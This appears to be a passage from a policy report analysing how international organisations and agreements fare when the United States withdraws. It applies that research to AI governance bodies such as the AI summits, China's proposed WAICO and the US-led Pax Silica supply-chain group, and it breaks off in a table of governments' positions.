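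A country's exit from a treaty has a modest effect on how often members join treaties. Schmidt calculates that the 25 members of an average treaty would normally make 368 decisions to join in seven years, but would make 339 after an exit, which is 29 fewer, or slightly more than one per country. In a summary of the published article, Schmidt notes that the damage spreads further when an exit has larger material consequences. Leaving a security or economic treaty hurt cooperation on other subjects, while leaving an environmental or human rights treaty did not. In later work, Schmidt found that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty but delays negotiations on other treaties.

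A loss this small is unlikely to keep the United States in an AI agreement it dislikes. It might not suffer even that loss if it drops a summit promise, or signs a convention and never ratifies it, because Schmidt's data cover only formal exits from treaties. Based on his results, leaving the Council of Europe's AI convention would also be unlikely to damage cooperation on other subjects, because the convention is about human rights.

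### The World Health Organization without the United States

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has recently lost a member that was both powerful and a founder. The United States helped to create it in 1948 and became its largest donor. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in 2020, but Biden cancelled it before it took effect. On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered the withdrawal again, and it took effect a year later. (The memorandum of January 2026 on 66 other bodies was separate.)

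The American exit severely damaged the WHO's finances. The United States had been giving it more than $600 million a year, roughly a sixth of its income. In May 2025 the members cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. They also agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%, but this brought in only about $90 million a year. By November the WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its posts by mid-2026. Other rich countries were cutting foreign aid at the same time, so the American exit was not the only cause.

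Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would also leave the World Health Organization, about two weeks after Trump ordered the United States to withdraw. But most members stayed, and in May they adopted a new agreement on preparing for pandemics. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States had stopped taking part in the negotiations when Trump ordered the withdrawal.

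von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the exit may have helped, since such a broad and binding treaty might have been impossible with the United States at the table. This is hard to verify. The talks had begun in 2022 and the United States had taken part for most of that time, so governments had probably settled much of the text before it left. The remaining members also postponed one of the hardest parts. Under the agreement, countries are to share samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and drug companies that take part are to offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The members left the details to an annex, which they had to adopt before any country could sign. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

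The WHO survived, and its members even agreed on stricter rules than before, but it is much less certain that the organisation and its rules will remain effective. Several of the largest vaccine makers are American, and the agreement places no duty on the US government to let doses leave the country in an emergency. The WHO also has fewer staff to detect outbreaks and help poor countries respond.

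### How far this applies to AI

The WHO had about 9,400 staff and compulsory dues when the United States announced its exit. Most AI bodies have nothing comparable. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat and depend on a new host each time, and the UN's scientific panel consists of 40 experts who rely on the UN for support. If organisations survive because they have a large staff, these bodies are fragile unless a larger organisation such as the UN or the OECD keeps paying for them.

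Many AI arrangements would not appear in the survival data, which cover only formal organisations with a treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The data exclude the AI summits and the international network of government institutes that test AI models. They include the OECD and the Council of Europe, but both do much besides AI and could survive for decades after their AI work had stopped.

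The United States is powerful and was a founder of both the OECD and that network, so the two clearest statistical results point in opposite directions. A founder's exit makes an organisation more likely to die, while a powerful member's exit seems to make this less likely. The researchers tested these effects separately, so they have no estimate for a state that is both. The experience of UNESCO and the WHO suggests that an organisation can survive losing such a member. A founder's exit also seems to be the worst sign when an organisation has lost its purpose, as the Tin Council had. Governments are unlikely to lose interest in AI soon, so a body that can pay its staff would probably outlast an American departure.

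But few powerful states have left an organisation whose subject they dominated as the United States dominates AI. An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Dijkstra and Debre cite Julia Gray's finding that only half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead or "zombies" that kept operating but made no progress. An AI body that met every year and published reports would count as alive in all of these studies, even if the leading American developers ignored it.

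That about half of the members that leave later return is also less reassuring for AI, because the technology can change a great deal while a country is away. The United States was outside UNESCO for about 20 years the first time and five the second, and UNESCO could continue much of its work on schools and historic sites in the meantime. AI changes faster than that work, and five years before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

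## Whether the remaining states can take over

An international organisation usually survives the loss of a powerful member, but someone has to take over that member's role. At the World Health Organization, higher dues from the other governments replaced only a small part of the American money, and money is the easiest contribution to replace. If the departing country supplied a huge market or controlled the main companies, the remaining states may be unable to replace what it provided, even if they want to.

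### Does cooperation need a dominant state?

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the Great Depression on a lack of leadership. In his account, Britain could no longer keep markets open and lend to countries in trouble, and the United States was not yet willing to. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, the idea that international cooperation depends on one dominant state, or hegemon. The hegemon gains so much from a stable order that it will maintain that order alone, and it is strong enough to make others follow the rules. According to the theory, if the hegemon loses interest, the institutions it supports will decay.

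Robert Keohane challenged this view in his 1984 book *After Hegemony*. He accepted that American power had helped create the institutions of the postwar economy, but argued that other governments had good reasons to keep them once that power declined. An institution gives its members information about one another and spares them from negotiating every deal from scratch. It is also easier to maintain than to create, so states may keep one they could no longer create.

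Suppose a shared laboratory for testing AI models costs $100 million a year. Its largest member gets benefits worth $120 million, so it pays the whole bill. Three middle-sized members get benefits worth $40 million each. If the largest member leaves, none of the three would pay for the laboratory alone, as hegemonic stability theory predicts. But if they split the bill, each pays about $33 million, which is less than the benefits it receives. The laboratory already has a building, a staff and a set of rules, so they only have to agree on how to share the cost.

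The outcome changes if the departing member is home to most of the companies whose models the laboratory tests. If those companies stop cooperating, the laboratory's value to each of the three remaining states might fall from $40 million to $10 million. They would then be spending $100 million for $30 million in total benefit, and would do better to close it.

### Willing and able

In *After Exit* (2021), the political scientist Tim Heinkelmann-Wild tested these ideas on 115 American withdrawals between 1945 and 2020. He included cases in which the United States stayed a member but stopped all funding, or signed an agreement but then refused to ratify it. He called an institution resilient if its membership, its members' commitment and its meetings all held up over the next ten years. About 65% of the institutions were resilient, including 80% of organisations and 55% of agreements.

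His explanation is that an institution holds up when other actors, whether powerful states or the institution's own officials, are willing and able to lead. He told Louis (2025), in an interview in *Multilateralism without the United States*, that new leaders need hard power, such as money and trade, to deal with the problem. He said they also need soft power, the ability to persuade others, because no single state can replace the United States and a new leader has to get others to join it.

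The 2021 statistics support this. Each additional powerful member raised the probability of resilience by about 2.5 percentage points. Institutions with precise rules, large staffs and enforcement powers were more resilient, as were those concerned with human rights. But the probability fell by about 29 points if the United States remained important to the problem or attacked the institution from outside.

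That last result matters most for AI, but it is the easiest to doubt. Heinkelmann-Wild judged American importance from newspapers, think-tank reports and academic studies. Writers who know that an agreement collapsed are more likely to call the United States indispensable. When he used the size of the American economy instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

His later figures are less encouraging. *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2025), an essay based on his doctoral thesis, covers 110 cases. Other states' support remained stable in 32 of them (29%). Another 62 institutions survived but showed signs of decay, and 16 failed. He calls this remarkable resilience, which is fair if the measure is survival, since 94 of the 110 institutions survived, but most of those 94 showed signs of decay. He coded the cases differently in the two studies, so the fall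 from 65% to 29% mainly shows how much the result depends on the definition used.

Even these figures may be too optimistic for institutions that depend heavily on the United States. Heinkelmann-Wild finds that the United States usually demands reforms where it can shape decisions, stays where it can at least block them, and leaves only where it can do neither. Because an institution's need for American money is one source of that influence, the institutions the United States leaves may be the ones that depend on it least.

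Two UN agencies that lost their American funding in Trump's first term show why the remaining states' willingness to take over matters. Other governments gave more to the Population Fund, which works on reproductive health. Other donors to the agency for Palestinian refugees also cut their funding, and the agency had to reduce its services sharply.

### Four agreements without the United States

The same three questions apply to each of these agreements: what the United States had supplied, who replaced it, and what was lost.

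| Agreement | American departure | What the US had supplied | Who led afterwards | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific Partnership | January 2017 | About 60% of the members' economic output | Japan, with help from Australia | Access to the American market |
| Iran nuclear deal | May 2018 | Relief from American sanctions | Britain, France, Germany and the EU | Trade with Iran, then Iran's compliance |
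| World Trade Organization (WTO) appeals | Blocked new judges from 2017 | Consent to appoint judges | The EU | Final rulings against countries outside the substitute |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | November 2020 and January 2026 | Emissions cuts and climate aid | The EU, with China | American cuts and aid |

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016. It could enter into force only if countries with 85% of the group's output ratified it, so the original treaty could not take effect after Trump withdrew the United States. Japan's prime minister had called the agreement meaningless without the United States, but Japan then led the effort to save it. The other eleven signed a new version in March 2018 that needed only six ratifications, from countries of any size, and it entered into force that December.

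After the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the remaining eleven countries kept most of the text but suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted. These included longer copyright terms and extra protection for drug companies' test data. Because the provisions were suspended rather than deleted, the eleven could restore them if the United States returned. The original twelve produced nearly 40% of the world's output and the eleven only about 13%, though Britain joined in December 2024. The agreement still works because Japan and Canada benefit from lower tariffs on each other's goods whatever the United States does. A rule requiring AI companies to test their models is much less useful if it doesn't cover the leading companies.

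European governments tried just as hard to save the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. When the United States left, it restored its own sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. The EU forbade European companies to comply, and Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a company to handle trade without dollars. But businesses such as the French oil company Total had far more to lose in America than in Iran, so they pulled out.

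The EU's trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year after the American exit, then began to break them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, while the deal allowed 3.67%. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after the three European governments triggered the process for restoring them. The Europeans were willing to lead, and most governments supported them, but the Europeans couldn't make private companies give up the American market.

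The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, without leaving the WTO. All members must agree to appoint the body's judges, and the United States refused because it thought the judges had exceeded their powers. Since 11 December 2019, the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A country that loses a dispute can now prevent the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing to the EU over its ban on nickel ore exports.

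In April 2020 the EU and other WTO members, including China, Brazil and Canada, set up a substitute appeals system in which arbitrators hear their appeals against one another. Heinkelmann-Wild told Louis that China let the EU lead because it thought Europe would be more persuasive. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, which brought the participants' share of world trade to about 57%. The arbitrators had decided only two appeals by the end of July 2025, though the prospect of a working appeal may also encourage countries to settle.

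The substitute preserves the old rules among its members but does not bind the United States. Bush withdrew his steel tariffs in 2003 after the WTO ruled against them. When it ruled against Trump's in December 2022, the Biden administration appealed the following month to the WTO's appeals court, which had no judges.

The Paris Agreement was easier to keep going, because each country sets its own target and no court has to enforce it. The United States, which produces about 13% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. By then no other country had left. Brazil's president Jair Bolsonaro had threatened to withdraw, but Heinkelmann-Wild says the EU used its trade power to keep Brazil in.

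Many countries raised their targets around the time of the first exit. The EU increased its planned cut for 2030 from 40% to at least 55% below the 1990 level in December 2020, and China promised to become carbon neutral before 2060. The agreement asks for new targets every five years, so they might have raised them anyway. The response to the second exit was slower. Only about a dozen countries met the February 2025 deadline for new targets, and the EU was nine months late. Trump also abandoned Biden's target of cutting American emissions to about half their 2005 level by 2030, and no foreign government could meet that target on America's behalf.

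### What officials can do

In *Donald Trump and the survival strategies of international organisations* (2022), Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues drew on 67 interviews with staff, diplomats and experts to examine how officials at NATO, the UN climate secretariat and the WTO responded to the first Trump administration. They expected officials with a strong leader, a well-organised staff, formal powers and allies outside the organisation to respond better.

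NATO had all four. Its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, was a former prime minister of Norway. He publicly agreed with Trump that allies should spend more on defence, and credited him on Fox News with an extra $100 billion in spending. NATO officials quietly resisted Trump's wish for friendlier relations with Russia. They and American diplomats also pressed the allies to agree on the declaration before the 2018 summit, so that Trump could not derail it.

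The UN climate secretariat had about 450 staff and few formal powers, and the American secretary of state refused to meet its head. But it had spent years building ties with cities, companies and campaign groups, partly because the United States had already abandoned the Kyoto Protocol. In 2017 about 1,200 American governors, mayors, business leaders and university presidents promised to keep working towards the Paris goals. The secretariat concentrated on supporting these allies and trying to keep other countries from leaving.

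WTO director-general Roberto Azevêdo stayed neutral while the organization's appeals body lost its judges. He didn't control that body's separate staff and had few allies in Washington. Dijkstra and colleagues found no purposeful response.

The researchers do not claim that the officials' choices decided what happened. NATO scored well on every factor and the WTO badly, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered. NATO also had strong support in Congress, while both American parties distrusted the WTO's appeals body. A leader like Stoltenberg might have failed at the WTO too. Their 2025 book, *The Survival of International Organizations*, extends the work to six cases and still emphasises leadership, organisation and outside allies.

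The AI summits and the UN panel have little of this, but AI rules have potential allies inside the United States. In September 2025 California, home to most of the leading American developers, passed a law that requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An American state can bind these companies in a way that foreign governments can't, though Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

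### What other governments could supply

Most AI bodies could replace American money fairly easily. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for its first two years, and that the EU set aside €1 billion to carry out and enforce the AI Act. An organisation can also prepare for a member's exit, as UNESCO did. It once relied on the United States for more than 20% of its budget but had reduced this to about 8% by the time Trump announced the latest withdrawal, according to LMU's *As US disengagement puts global institutions to the test, what's sustaining them* (2025), an interview with Heinkelmann-Wild.

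Governments that can pay for a secretariat may still have far too little money to match the companies' spending and build a rival to the models it is supposed to oversee. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026.

The EU is the most obvious replacement leader. It has a detailed law, a large market and experience of leading at the WTO and on climate. But in the LMU interview, Heinkelmann-Wild said the EU had done less to defend international institutions in Trump's second term than in his first. He blamed the rise of right-wing populists, the effects of the pandemic, and Russia's war against Ukraine, which has increased defence spending and made Europeans afraid to provoke the United States, which protects them. Any of these could also weaken European leadership on AI.

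Britain would mainly contribute specialists in testing models. Canada has influential researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence by experts from many countries. Neither country has enough developers of its own for a shared rule to have much effect.

Japan has more experience of keeping an agreement together. It rescued the Pacific trade deal and led the 2023 G7 talks that produced the Hiroshima code of conduct. Its companies also make important materials and machines for chip factories. India could bring in developing countries that might distrust a European plan, and it showed by hosting the Delhi summit that it can assemble a large group. But India's priority is access to AI, and it has joined Washington's supply-chain group, so it has little reason to lead a coalition for stricter rules.

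Together, these governments could probably replace America's money, diplomacy and much of its expertise, but they could not replace its authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has authority over several strong developers, but that would only help to bind Chinese companies. On Heinkelmann-Wild's theory, then, a regime for frontier AI has many possible leaders, but the United States remains essential to the problem, which is the condition that most reduced resilience in his data.

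The United States may also not leave a vacancy for other states to fill. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the second Trump administration mixes exits with other tactics, such as disrupting a body from inside, staying and trying to narrow its mandate, or setting up alternatives. If a country left an AI body, a European government could offer to pay the missing dues. It would have a harder job if American diplomats stayed and objected to every proposal for tests.

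### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Ten of the signatories are African countries and twelve are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony.

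Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November. By then there were 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so it still needed two more.

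Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO will cover only civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people in poorer countries, encouraging open-source development and aligning national rules and technical standards. It will have a secretariat and a council of all members, which is supposed to decide by consensus but can use a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision.

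None of these tasks would require a developer to test a model or hold back a dangerous one. The council might adopt stricter rules later, and Magliveras thinks binding principles are possible. But most members joined an organisation that promises them technology, and they could object to rules that delayed it. China would also have to accept limits on its own companies. For now, WAICO is better placed to spread Chinese models and standards than to take over the safety work that the United States has abandoned.

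Magliveras warns that the low threshold could let WAICO start work with only three members, and that its future would be uncertain if few others followed. It would also depend heavily on China, which proposed it, hosts it and ratified first. A member must give at least a year's notice before leaving, four times as long as under the Council of Europe's AI convention. This would delay a Chinese exit, but the others would still have to work out how to manage without China.

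China has seldom tried to take over bodies that the United States left. Heinkelmann-Wild told Louis that Western countries usually filled the gap, with the UN industrial agency UNIDO as an exception. As Western members left UNIDO, China increased its contributions and used its influence to win UN approval for its foreign infrastructure projects. A German head of the agency has since reduced that influence. If Europeans neglect the UN's AI bodies, China could gain influence through them much more easily than by building WAICO.

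### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries that can't compete alone with the United States or China could also act together. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged these "middle powers" to cooperate. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so they wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

The most ambitious proposals would have these countries build advanced AI jointly, as European countries combined their aircraft industries to create Airbus. A coalition with its own frontier model would be harmed less by losing access to American ones, and could impose its rules on its own developer. But the project would need a huge amount of money. The EU announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres in 2025, a small fraction of what American companies are spending in a year. The project would probably also have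 to buy American chips, so the US government could still obstruct it.

A coalition could instead use its position in the chip supply chain as leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. Together with Japan, these countries could seriously harm American AI companies by withholding supplies. But the threat would be hard to believe, because all four rely on the United States for defence and sell a great deal to the companies they would be threatening.

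Washington is also recruiting some of these countries for Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that India joined. Wilkinson and colleagues describe this as cooperation based on what each member can supply, whereas the old alliance with Europe rested on shared democratic principles. They note that the writer Anton Leicht thinks such a coalition may eventually be stronger than the old alliance. If he is right, Japan and South Korea would have good reasons to stay close to Washington even when they disagreed with its AI policy.

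A more modest coalition seems easier to form. Its members could pay for shared testing, report AI incidents to one another, and agree on rules for AI in their own hospitals and public services. Like the eleven Pacific countries, they would get some benefit even if the United States stayed out, and they could leave a place for it to return. The coalition would catch faults in released models and help its members prepare for attacks, but it could not stop an American company from training a dangerous model.

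### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or coalitions can break the current deadlock. They argue that governments may agree on serious AI rules only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging, for example if AI systems froze financial markets or an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis by drafting treaties, agreeing on emergency contacts and giving public AI institutes a formal role in the response.

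Past crises have not always led governments to cooperate. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board and made banks hold more capital. After the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked computers in about 100 countries and disrupted British hospitals, Britain improved its response to cyberattacks, but there was little new international regulation. COVID-19 killed far more people, yet governments blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

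They conclude from these three cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to coordinate a response. This is plausible, but three cases can't establish it, especially since the researchers drew the conditions from those same cases.

The response to the 2008 financial crisis weakens the hope that other states can replace the United States, even though it is the best example offered in support of that hope. The US Federal Reserve lent huge sums in dollars to foreign central banks, and the US government helped lead the reforms that followed. This fits Kindleberger's argument that a crisis needs a dominant state willing to act. If an AI crisis came while Washington still opposed international rules, the other governments might have a treaty ready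 but lack the most important signature, that of the United States.

An AI crisis might well resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals, the United States would probably blame China, and China might blame the criminals or the hospitals' poor security. The harm would be uneven and the cause disputed, so at least two of the four conditions would be missing. Some AI disasters could also do so much harm that better rules afterwards would do little to make up for it.

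Governments do not always need a disaster before they act. Wilkinson and colleagues praise the Kigali Amendment as a text that was ready years before its adoption in 2016, but governments adopted it because their interests had aligned, not in response to a catastrophe. In 2026 Washington began restraining frontier models after their hacking ability jumped, and agreed to talks with China after a summer of fairly small incidents. Warnings seem to be enough to prompt domestic controls and bilateral talks, but they have not yet produced a binding agreement.

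The advice to prepare is sound even if the prediction is wrong, because a treaty takes little work to draft and would be useful whenever governments became willing to sign. The drafters should also plan for the possibility that the United States won't sign. The Pacific countries had to rewrite their threshold after losing their largest member, which took more than a year, and there might not be that much time in an AI crisis.

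## When the departing government presses others to follow

A government that abandons an agreement may also press the other members to leave. In the ten-state example with a penalty of 4 on outsiders, nine states remained after one left. Each earned 13 by staying and would have earned 12 by following. Suppose the departing state threatens tariffs that would reduce each remaining state's payoff by 2. Staying is then worth 11, so they leave. If the departing state instead founds a rival group worth 2 to any state that changes sides, they also leave, because leaving is worth 14 and staying is worth 13.

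The margin holding the nine together was only 1, so a rich country could overcome it cheaply. It also wouldn't have to pressure all nine, because each state that leaves means fewer remain to penalise the next one. In recent years the United States has put this kind of pressure on two agreements outside AI, one on ships' emissions and one on company tax.

### The vote on ships' emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. On 11 April 2025, its environment committee approved a Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States had walked out of the talks that week and warned other governments of "reciprocal measures" if the plan went ahead.

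The framework would have set two yearly targets for the emissions from each unit of energy a large ship uses. For 2028, the easier target was 4% below the 2008 average and the harder one was 17% below. Ships that missed them would have paid $380 for each tonne above the easier target and $100 for each tonne between the two targets. A ship that emits 10,000 tonnes a year and is still at the 2008 average would have paid for 400 tonnes at the higher price and 1,300 at the lower one, a total of $282,000. The money would have gone into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

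The members still had to adopt the approved framework before it could become law. Adoption requires two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to the relevant pollution treaty. The April vote, with 80% in favour, suggested that adoption would be easy.

On 10 October 2025, four days before the session that was due to adopt the framework, three members of Trump's cabinet published a list of measures they were considering against countries that supported it. The measures included banning those countries' ships from American ports or charging them extra fees, restricting visas for their crews, and imposing sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven climate policies". Several delegates told journalists that American officials had also threatened them personally. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

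The motion to adjourn needed only a simple majority, but the framework would probably have failed a vote on adoption too. If the same 106 governments had voted the same way on adoption, it would have received 46% of the votes, short of the two-thirds it needed.

The swing had other causes besides American threats. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had opposed the framework from the start, and some large Greek shipping companies disliked it. Greece and Cyprus abstained in October although the EU supported it. But the text had not changed since April, while the American campaign had become much more aggressive, so the threats probably explain a good part of the swing.

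The delay gave opponents another year to weaken the plan. They had little success at first, and in early September Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the plan was still largely intact. By late November, several delegations were arguing that the pollution treaty could not be used to impose any compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). The IMO had reserved 4 December for the postponed vote but gave the day to its regular committee.

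That committee agreed on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that later splits in two, but does not specify when the split will happen or how strict either target will be. A company that misses its target could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the countries that backed this option. The United States had proposed a voluntary reward scheme.

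The rules would now take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that negotiations next April will deal only with the new text. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on the detailed guidelines and checks the rules will need.

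He has a point, since governments have to enforce the rules on ships in their own ports. But most members still supported the original framework, according to Carbon Brief. By waiting for unity, they gave its opponents something close to a veto. Tonga warned that the new text only postpones the main disputes.

The IMO has therefore survived as an institution, and the United States is still a member. The framework's content is weaker and partly undecided, and it has had no effect because it never became law. Since 2024, the EU's carbon market has required ships that call at European ports to pay for some of their emissions. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants the IMO's rules, once in force, to replace regional charges, so a weak global rule might displace a stronger European one.

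### The minimum tax on large companies

In October 2021, in talks led by the OECD, more than 130 countries and territories agreed that multinational groups with yearly revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. The agreement was meant to stop countries from cutting their tax rates to attract companies.

The 15% global minimum tax was designed to work even if some countries refused to take part. If a subsidiary pays only 5% in one country, that country can collect the missing 10%. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect it under a backstop called the undertaxed profits rule. A government could therefore stay out but could not shield its companies from the tax by doing so, which gave the agreement a stronger defence against a reversal than most international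 agreements have had.

The Biden administration had supported the global minimum tax agreement, but Congress never passed the laws to carry it out. On 20 January 2025 Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States unless Congress acted. He also told the Treasury to prepare measures against countries that taxed American companies under it. Dozens of countries, including Japan, Britain and most of the EU, had already put the tax into law.

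On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a retaliatory tax, section 899. It would have raised American tax rates by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points, on investors and companies from countries with "unfair" taxes, including the undertaxed profits rule. Congress's tax economists estimated that it would bring in $116 billion over ten years.

Carrying out the threat would also have hurt the United States, because foreigners own trillions of dollars' worth of American shares and bonds. Many financial firms lobbied against it. But the other G7 countries reached an understanding with the United States before Congress had decided whether to go ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the understanding on 26 June and asked Congress to remove section 899, which it did. Two days later, the G7 confirmed that groups with an American parent would be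 exempt from the undertaxed profits rule and from the rule that lets a parent's home country collect the tax. In January 2026 the wider group of more than 145 countries and territories accepted the exemption, for financial years starting that month or later.

The official justification is that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but that tax is weaker. Suppose a German group and an American group each earn $100 million in Germany, taxed at 30%, and $100 million on an island that has no profit tax. Under the international rules, which apply the minimum to each country separately, the German group owes another $15 million for the island. The American rules combine the profits and taxes from both countries. The American group has paid $30 million on $200 million, or 15%, which is above the American minimum of about 14%, so it owes nothing more.

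The island could still introduce its own 15% tax and collect the $15 million from both groups. The exemption does not affect such domestic taxes, and Ireland, where many American companies book large profits, has had one since 2024. So the agreement survived as an institution, and its rules still apply to companies from other countries. It still partly affects American companies, but only where the country in which they report the profits chooses to tax them. The OECD estimated in 2024 that the minimum tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year, but it will now raise less.

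Washington could settle for an exemption here because a multinational can't easily change the country of its parent company. A similar exemption for American ships would have wrecked the shipping framework, since an owner can register a ship under another flag within days. An exemption for American companies would be easy to write into an AI agreement, but it would ruin the agreement because those companies make nearly all the frontier models.

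### Pax Silica

In AI, the United States has also built its own group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the seven founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and by August 2026 there were 25. The European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

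The founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, which is not binding, affirms that a reliable supply chain is "indispensable to our mutual economic security". American officials presented a second text, formally titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, at the group's Washington summit in June 2026. They called it the Declaration on AI Opportunity, and 35 countries had signed it by August.

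The signatories of the June text support "pro-innovation" regulation and want to make it easier for companies to test, deploy and expand AI systems. They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will explore exporting AI technology together. They also want more private investment in data centres and easier access to computing power. The text uses soft verbs throughout, such as "aim", "seek", "plan" and "aspire". It mentions "secure and trusted" AI but contains no commitment to test models, report incidents or hold back a dangerous system.

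Ten governments signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, on 15 November 2026. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), which summarises the version released by the State Department, describes shared definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and plans for five working groups, on subjects including the security of production chains and the adoption of AI in important industries. The declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade restrictions.

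The signatories also promised to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that would give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage, according to a Korean report on the agreement, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026). In the same report, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign the following week.

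### The American case and China's reply

Helberg argues that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, not as something to restrict. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his speech at the June summit, where he said that a country should specialise in the parts of the technology it does well and rely on trusted partners for the rest. His colleague Christopher Landau said that companies, not governments, had built frontier AI, and dismissed the "myth" of global AI governance through the UN or China's new organisation, WAICO.

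Part of this is persuasive. No country makes all the chips, machines and minerals that AI needs, so even a government that wants strict safety rules has good reason to protect its supplies. Pax Silica also seems friendlier to some partners than Biden's policy was. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to a Biden rule on chip exports that put them in a second tier, a generation behind the frontier. All three have now signed the San Francisco Declaration. But neither point explains why supply cooperation should replace safety rules. A government can buy chips from its allies and also require tests of the models that run on them.

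China's foreign ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a large market. The economic point is reasonable, but China is a poor advocate for openness. It used its near-monopoly on certain minerals against the United States in their tariff war, and ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) reports that China was considering limiting foreign access to Chinese models.

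### Whether Pax Silica displaces safety work

Some members of Pax Silica are clearly still interested in safety rules, which suggests that it has not replaced safety coordination. On 22 September 2026, the Dutch government published a statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. They also wanted outside experts to assess the models, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body to verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of those who signed and some who did not.

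| Government | Signed the Pax Silica Declaration | Among the first ten to sign in San Francisco | Joined the September call for compulsory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
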